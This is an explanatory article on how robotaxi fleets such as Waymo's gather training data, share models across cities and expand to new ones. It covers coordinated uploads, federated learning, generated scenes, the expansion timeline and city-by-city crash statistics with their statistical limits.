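Suppose the classes are cyclists and pedestrians, and each car can upload 120 images. Car 1 works downtown and can send any mixture of the two. Car 2 works in a suburb with few cyclists, where its software often mistakes pedestrians for cyclists. Even if Car 2 sends only images its software labelled "cyclist", just 36 of the 120 will show cyclists, and the other 84 will show pedestrians.

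If each car ignores the other, it chooses the mix that comes closest to the target by itself. Car 1's best choice is 60 cyclists and 60 pedestrians, which is a straight-line distance of 85 from the target on a graph of the two classes. Car 2 sends its 36 cyclists and 84 pedestrians.

| | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 alone | 60 | 60 |
| Car 2 alone | 36 | 84 |
| **Total without coordination** | **96** | **144** |
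| Car 1, knowing car 2's plan | 84 | 36 |
| Car 2 | 36 | 84 |
| **Total with coordination** | **120** | **120** |

Without coordination, the fleet ends up with 24 too few cyclists and 24 too many pedestrians. When the cars coordinate, car 1 makes up for what car 2 cannot supply. This moves car 1's own upload further from the target, to a distance of 91, but makes the fleet's total exactly right.

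In Akcin and colleagues' proposed method, each car starts with the plan it would make alone and tells the others what it expects to send. The cars then take turns revising their plans, each treating the others' plans as fixed, until none would gain by changing, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The researchers proved that this equilibrium gives the same total as a central planner with full knowledge of every car. The cars do not have to reveal their models or everything they have seen.

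They tested the method on four collections of images, with 10 or 20 simulated cars. They compared it with a "greedy" method, in which each car plans alone, and a "uniform" method, in which each car tries to send equal numbers of images from each class. They then trained image-recognition models on the uploaded images. The table compares the results with those of the greedy method.

| Dataset | What the model had to recognise | Reduction in distance from the target | Gain in accuracy |
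|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 23.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects and animals | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| Adverse-Weather | Weather in driving scenes | 40.3% | 21.9% |
| DeepDrive | Weather in driving scenes | 38.7% | 12.4% |

Balancing the dataset did not always improve the model much. On CIFAR-10, coordination brought the uploads much closer to the target, but accuracy hardly changed. The gains were larger for driving scenes, where the original data was uneven. In DeepDrive, most rainy scenes come from New York and most foggy ones from San Francisco, so a fleet that ignored location could easily collect too much of one and too little of the other.

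This is research, and no operator is known to choose its uploads this way. The models recognised weather, which is much easier to label than an unusual cyclist. The method also requires every car to communicate with the others, which Akcin and colleagues say does not scale to extremely large fleets. A company that owns all its cars could make the plan centrally. Somebody also has to set the target, so the cars will not look for cargo bikes until an engineer has defined cargo bikes as a class.

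### Sharing models instead of recordings

In federated learning, cars train on their own recordings and send back only the changes to the model. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sense4FL*, describe how one round works. A central server sends the current model to a selection of cars. Each car adjusts the model using the data it has collected along its route and returns its version. The server averages the versions it receives:

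*w* = Σ ρ<sub>v</sub> *w*<sub>v</sub> ÷ Σ ρ<sub>v</sub>

Here *w*<sub>v</sub> is the list of numbers in car *v*'s version and ρ<sub>v</sub> is the weight the server gives that version. The server then sends out the average, and the next round begins.

With federated learning, cars send a model instead of video, which can save a lot of data. Ma and colleagues calculate that one high-definition camera produces 1,493 megabits of uncompressed video a second, while a common object detector takes up about 52 megabytes, as much data as 0.28 seconds of that video. In practice the difference is smaller, because operators can compress video and the cars have to send the model again in each round. Federated learning also keeps the recordings and their exact locations inside the car.

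Differences between cities make the averaging harder. Suppose a single number in the model determined how far a car moves into the bike lane before a right turn. Cars in California would learn about 1.5 metres, and cars in Oregon would learn 0. The average, 0.75 metres, would leave the car straddling the line, which is wrong in both states. In a real model, millions of numbers determine such behaviour, and the model could learn both turns if its input also included the state. Without that information, what each state's cars learn makes the shared model worse for the other state.

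Cities also differ in their mix of road users. In *FedRAV*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared street photographs from European cities. Hamburg's photographs showed more cars, traffic signs and people than Erfurt's, and Strasbourg's showed more people but fewer cars than Bochum's. If most of the participating cars drive where cyclists are rare, the shared model will tend to predict few cyclists everywhere.

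Ma and colleagues choose cars whose likely routes will together give a fair sample of the region. Zhai and colleagues divide the area into regions by similarity in location and mix of objects, and train a model for each one. They then give each car a version that draws more on the models that help it. On three driving datasets, their method was at least 3.69% more accurate than the other federated methods they tested.

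However, a car can only learn from its recordings if they have correct labels. Akcin and colleagues object that federated learning usually assumes the car has these labels, which is unlikely for anything rare. A car that mistakes a cargo bike for a pedestrian would train on that mistake and pass the result on to the other cars. Robotaxi operators need federated learning less than carmakers whose customers own the cars and may not want to share video. The operators own their cars and can bring selected recordings to a central office for people to check.

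### Generated training scenes

If the recordings contain only a few examples, engineers can try to make more. *M4World* (2026) tested this with a truck that carries trees, which is rare enough that detectors often miss it. Researchers adapted a video-generating model with a few real clips of the truck, then used written descriptions and pictures to generate new clips of it under different conditions. After training on these clips, a detector found more of the real trucks and did about as well as before on ordinary objects.

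Other projects start from existing recordings. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns videos from a single camera, such as a dashcam, into scenes that show what all the cameras on a self-driving car would have recorded. These videos are useful because people have filmed many more strange events than any fleet has encountered. In simulated tests, driving models trained on the converted scenes handled rare events better.

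Operators also use generated scenes. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February 2026. In one example, its car avoids a vehicle driving the wrong way, in a scene that begins as a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar readings. Waymo can also change the weather or time of day in a recorded scene with a written instruction. It trains its driving software in such simulations by reinforcement learning, which rewards the software for good actions and penalises it for bad ones.

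Generated scenes are better at closing gaps in appearance than gaps in behaviour. A few photographs may be enough for a generator to reproduce the look of a cargo bike, but they contain little about how its rider brakes, turns or pulls out around a van. If the generator bases that behaviour on ordinary cyclists in other cities, the driving software will learn it as if cargo bike riders really moved that way. The virtual replicas that operators use for testing have the same weakness.

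The realism of the scenes also matters, but outsiders can seldom check it. Waabi, another self-driving company, claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, based on how closely its software's driving there matches its driving on real roads. The company devised the test itself, and other companies do not publish comparable figures, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on it.

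A further risk is that Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic could share the same errors, because all three derive from one foundation model. Sharing a model lets an improvement in one benefit the others. But if the model misrepresents how cyclists in a new city behave, the simulator may generate the wrong behaviour, the driving software may learn to predict it, and the Critic may not flag the error. Recordings of real cyclists from that city provide an independent check.

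### One model or one for each city?

An operator could give all its cars the same model or adapt a separate version for each city. Waymo appears to share most of its software across cities, since its recalls over school buses and floods covered cars throughout the fleet. It favours a few large models over many specialised ones, which it says become impossible to maintain as a service grows. Waymo was comparing models for different tasks, such as finding pedestrians and reading traffic lights, but the argument also applies to separate models for each city.

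A shared model can learn from every city. In Waymo's detection experiment, training on the cities' combined data gave the best scores for everything except pedestrians in San Francisco. A city with few cyclists gains the most, because its own recordings would never contain enough cyclists.

Engineers also find faults sooner in shared software. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 miles and the fleet drives 2 million miles a week. With one version, engineers would expect to see the fault 20 times in the first week. If ten cities each had their own version and an equal share of the miles, they would expect to see a fault in one version about twice that week, with a 14% chance of not seeing it at all. However, the shared version exposes passengers and cyclists in all ten cities to the fault until the operator fixes it.

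Local versions make more sense where local rules conflict, as California's and Oregon's do on right turns. They might also perform better on the limited computers inside the cars. Waymo's largest models are too big to run there, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them, and a small model might do better if it had to learn only one city. But the operator would have to test every version after each change, and a car driving between cities would have to switch models on the way, perhaps at a point on the freeway where neither model had much training.

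A compromise is to use the same model across cities and give it local information, such as the traffic rules for each street. This works for differences that engineers know about and can write down. For habits that nobody has described, engineers could tell the model which city it is in and let it learn them from recordings, but a new city would have few recordings.

The design of the model may affect how well it combines data from different places. In Waymo's 2025 challenge for rare driving scenes, some teams added recordings from other datasets to their training data. *WOD-E2E* reports that models that reasoned in words before choosing a path improved clearly, while those that generated paths directly from the images improved only a little. It suggests that reasoning in words helps a model use general knowledge about driving even when the streets look different. But the teams also used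 different training methods, so the comparison cannot show that the reasoning itself made the difference.

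## Does driving in many cities make the next one easier?

Waymo says that driving in many cities makes the next one easier. When it announced driverless operations in five new cities in November 2025, it wrote that the local differences its software has to learn were "becoming fewer with every city". It gave no figures and did not explain what counts as a difference. Waymo has since opened cities much faster, and its injury-crash rates are well below its estimates for human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most, but neither fact shows how much was new to the software in each city.

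Driving in many cities plausibly makes the next one easier, because much of driving is the same everywhere. In a post written when it served only San Francisco and part of the Phoenix area, Waymo argued that its cars could carry general skills, such as driving around construction zones, from place to place, leaving its engineers free to concentrate on local climates, rules and habits.

But local differences can become fewer with every city without ever running out. Suppose that each kind of local situation *i* occurs in a share *q*<sub>i</sub> of cities, independently of the others. After *n* cities, the expected number of kinds that the next city has and the earlier ones lacked is:

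Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> (1 − *q*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

In an invented example, there are 100 common kinds of situation, each found in half of all cities, and 1,000 rare kinds, each found in one city in a hundred.

| City entered | New common kinds | New rare kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 6th | 1.6 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| 16th | under 0.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The total falls by four-fifths over the first five cities and then hardly changes, because almost all the situations that are still new are rare. Rare situations are also the hardest to find in a few months of testing. Waymo's statement would be true at each new city. A new country could raise the total again, since many of its signs, rules and habits would not have appeared in any earlier city.

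### From one city to fifteen

Waymo opened its first five cities over about five years and the next ten within twelve months.

| Date | Cities open to at least some of the public | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Phoenix |
| 2022 | 2 | San Francisco |
| November 2025 | 5 | Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta |
| February 2026 | 10 | Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando |
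| July 2026 | 11 | Nashville |
| September 2026 | 14 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa |
| November 2026 | 15 | Las Vegas |

The count of five comes from Wessling's *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (2025), and the count of ten from Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities*. Quartz (2026) named the 11 cities Waymo served in July, and Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) put the total at 14. The total had reached 15 by 3 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and was still 15 in early December, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relayed TechCrunch.

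A "city" in this count can be a small zone. Critics often point out that Waymo does not cover all of any city it serves, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026). Waymo serves 24 square miles in Las Vegas (KTNV's *Autonomous taxi service Waymo begins service to Harry Reid International Airport*) and served 210 square miles in Los Angeles before its latest extension there. A company that starts with a few well-chosen districts meets fewer local differences than one that starts with a whole city.

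Waymo also opens most cities to invited riders first. Going from invited riders to anyone with the app took about six months in Dallas and Houston, according to Waymo, but about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, which both opened fully on 14 October (Waymo's *From the road* (2026)). San Antonio opened fully the same day. It had opened to invited riders in February, but service then paused for a long time because of floods.

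The faster pace fits Waymo's claim, but it could have other causes. A company with more money can work on many cities at once, which raises the number of launches a year even if each city takes as long as before. It can also send more cars to each city. Fifty test cars can drive as far in 30 days as ten can in 150, so a launch could come four months earlier even if the city was just as hard for the software.

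The choice of cities also affects how easy it is to expand. Six of the ten cities that Waymo added after November 2025 are in states where it already carried passengers. Dallas, Houston and San Antonio have the same state traffic laws as Austin; Orlando and Tampa have the same ones as Miami; and San Diego has the same ones as San Francisco. If engineers had already written a state's rules into the software, they would have had little to add. Most of the ten cities also have mild winters. Denver is the main exception, and Quartz describes it as central to the company's move into colder places.

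### London and Munich

In August 2026 Waymo hoped to carry the public in London as early as September, according to Engadget's *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*. It missed that date because it lacked a permit from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and operating guidelines from Transport for London. The service is now unlikely to start before 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. Neither the delay in London nor the quick launch in Tampa shows how well the software copes with those cities.

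Waymo announced in *Servus München* (25 August 2026) that it would soon begin its usual mapping and supervised testing in Munich. It aims to open the service towards the end of 2027, about 16 months after the announcement. In San Francisco, it took about a year to go from expanding its tests to removing the driver. These periods cannot show whether Munich is harder, because they end at different milestones and the Munich plan includes time for permits.

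Winter in Munich will test Waymo's software in conditions that its driving in American cities has covered poorly. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, acknowledged that snow and ice remain among the hardest conditions for self-driving cars, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Robotaxiurile Waymo ajung pentru prima dată în Uniunea Europeană*. Waymo still kept safety drivers in its cars in some American cities with severe winters.

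### Tests that hold a city back

A better test is to leave a city out of a model's training data and then measure how well the model drives there. When Poh and colleagues left out Pittsburgh, two driving systems did clearly worse there and about the same elsewhere, so training on the other cities did not make up for the missing data.

In Waymo's detection experiment, combining training data from different places improved detection, which supports the idea that data from one place helps in another. But the combined data included data from the place where the detector was tested, while an operator entering a new city has little or no data from that city.

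Both experiments compare results with and without data from one place. They do not show how performance in an unseen city changes as the number of training cities rises from one to five to fifteen, which is what Waymo's claim is about. They also used public datasets that are far smaller than Waymo's own recordings.

The British company Wayve relies even more than Waymo on applying what its software learned in one place to another. The software learns to drive without the detailed local maps that Waymo's staff make before a launch, according to UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*, which relays a report from Autocar. In principle, this lets Wayve skip one of the slowest steps in entering a city. In September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in 15 cars that use Wayve's software, each with a safety driver.

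One of those cars stopped behind a car parked in the middle of the road in Whitehall, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. A single mistake like this could happen in any city. London is also a poor test of how well Wayve's software transfers to new cities, since Britain is the company's home market. The launch is also less demanding than a driverless one would be, because the safety driver can correct the software.

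### Crash rates by city

Crash records show how safe the cars are after a launch. Waymo's safety data page lists 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. It compares the number of Waymo crashes that caused injuries with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
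|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers depends on the human crash rate as well as on Waymo's driving. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix.

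Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Austin and Atlanta, the two areas with the fewest miles, have the lowest and second-highest rates. Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles. The table therefore shows no sign that newer cities are more or less dangerous for the software. It includes none of the ten cities added since November 2025.

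Waymo calculated these figures itself, from crash reports it must file with NHTSA and mileage it publishes voluntarily. It has described the methods in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. For the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, raises the injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, and it acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may differ from city to city.

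The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, checked Waymo's record with a different method. In a July preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of these describe scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each description and counted only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

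Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Earlier studies using other methods had found overall reductions of 55% and 64%. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the company has maintained its level of safety while expanding.

Their yearly counts also allow a rough test of Waymo's claim. If each new city is easier than the last, the cars should crash less often in their early years there than they did in their early years in the previous city.

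| City and early years | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles (95% range) | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2021–22 | 0.78 | 1 | 1.3 (0.03–7.1) | 4.3 |
| San Francisco, 2022–23 | 2.53 | 6 | 2.4 (0.9–5.2) | 2.6 |
| Los Angeles, 2023–24 | 5.17 | 6 | 1.2 (0.4–2.5) | 4.0 |
| Austin, 2024 | 0.56 | 2 | 3.6 (0.4–13) | 3.5 |

The rates go up, down and up again, and the ranges are so wide that they would fit steady improvement, no change or worsening. Waymo had also begun driverless service in Phoenix a year before the period in the first row. The trend looks clearer within a single city, San Francisco, where the rate fell from 2.4 per million in 2023 to 1.4 in 2024, although the 2023 figure is again based on six crashes. Such an improvement could come from better software or from practice on the same streets, and neither would show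 that the next city will be easier.

### How much safer are cyclists?

Waymo reports nine crashes that injured a cyclist in its 271.3 million miles, 86% fewer than the 65 it would expect from human drivers. If the expected figure is right, the reduction could still be anywhere from roughly 74% to 94% because of chance alone.

The IIHS study found no such benefit. It counted three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. The 95% range is 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high.

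Most of the disagreement comes from the crash rates used for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark works out at 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, nearly five times the IIHS rate of 0.05. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and location probably explains much of the rest. The San Francisco area supplied 30% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles in the IIHS study. That study also covered whole metropolitan areas, including suburbs that Waymo's cars did not serve.

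At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had nine, about a third fewer, and a difference that small could be chance. This comparison probably understates the reduction, because Waymo's cars drive in dense districts where people cycle more, which Waymo's own benchmark tries to account for. Still, the claimed 86% reduction depends heavily on how well that benchmark matches the streets the cars use.

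Another caution in the IIHS study is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in its 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people on board to injure. This matters less for cyclists, who are just as exposed whether or not the car has a passenger.

Nobody can make the same comparison for most other operators because, unlike Waymo, they do not publish their mileage. In Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, IIHS called on NHTSA to make every company disclose it. Waymo said it supported better reporting.

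### What a record of no crashes can show

An operator that has just entered a city may report that nobody has been seriously hurt there. How much this shows depends on the distance driven. If serious crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per million miles, the chance of having none in *m* million miles is exp(−λ*m*). The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of a clean record is:

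λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *m*

This is the 95% upper bound, and it applies to any kind of event that has not yet happened.

| Miles without the event | 95% upper bound, per million miles |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 3 |
| 8.6 million (Atlanta) | 0.35 |
| 92.1 million (Phoenix) | 0.03 |

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which its safety page lists as a 100% reduction. The human benchmark there is 0.22 such crashes per million miles, below the upper bound of 0.35 for Waymo's rate. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same record. The result is encouraging, but Atlanta's data alone cannot show that the cars have fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

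Evidence about cyclists builds up just as slowly. Waymo's average benchmark for human drivers is 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles. A fleet would have to drive 12.5 million miles without such a crash before the upper confidence bound on its crash rate fell below that benchmark. At a hypothetical 100,000 miles a week in a new city, that would take almost two and a half years. If cyclists there ride differently in a way that doubles the risk, the increase will not be visible in the crash statistics for a long time.

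Before a company has a safety record in a new city, its case for safety there rests on its record elsewhere. Waymo argues that its results build confidence that its safety process will work equally well in new areas. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to places where the company has yet to launch. Waymo's argument is reasonable for skills needed in both old and new cities, such as braking for a car that runs a red light. But a record from Phoenix and San Francisco is poor evidence of how the cars will handle a local habit found in neither city.

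### A good average and an unsolved problem

A new city also has so little weight in the fleet's total that a serious danger to its residents would barely change the overall crash rate. Suppose the city supplies 1% of the miles and has ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, 6.7 per million miles instead of 0.67. The fleet's overall rate would rise to 0.73, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

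A growing number of crashes doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in a year, according to the Los Angeles Times, though most caused no injuries. But the company's reported crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023.

Crash statistics leave out some problems. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus or blocks a bike lane adds nothing to the count if it touches nobody. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something hits its car, as police data does for human drivers. If a cyclist swerves around a Waymo in the bike lane and another car hits them, the crash does not count against Waymo.

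Waymo's cars have repeatedly had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Three of them drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, five months after the company had recalled its cars over the same weakness, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. Earlier cases had occurred in California and Arizona. California then banned the cars from its freeways, while Waymo still claimed on its website a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. The ban doesn't contradict that figure, because the figure covers only surface streets and the ban concerned what might happen on freeways.

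Handling construction zones was also Waymo's example of a skill that carries over from one place to another. The company uses much the same software everywhere, so weaknesses carry over too. Driving millions of miles in fifteen cities can make the cars more familiar with what those cities have in common and still leave every car with the same fault.
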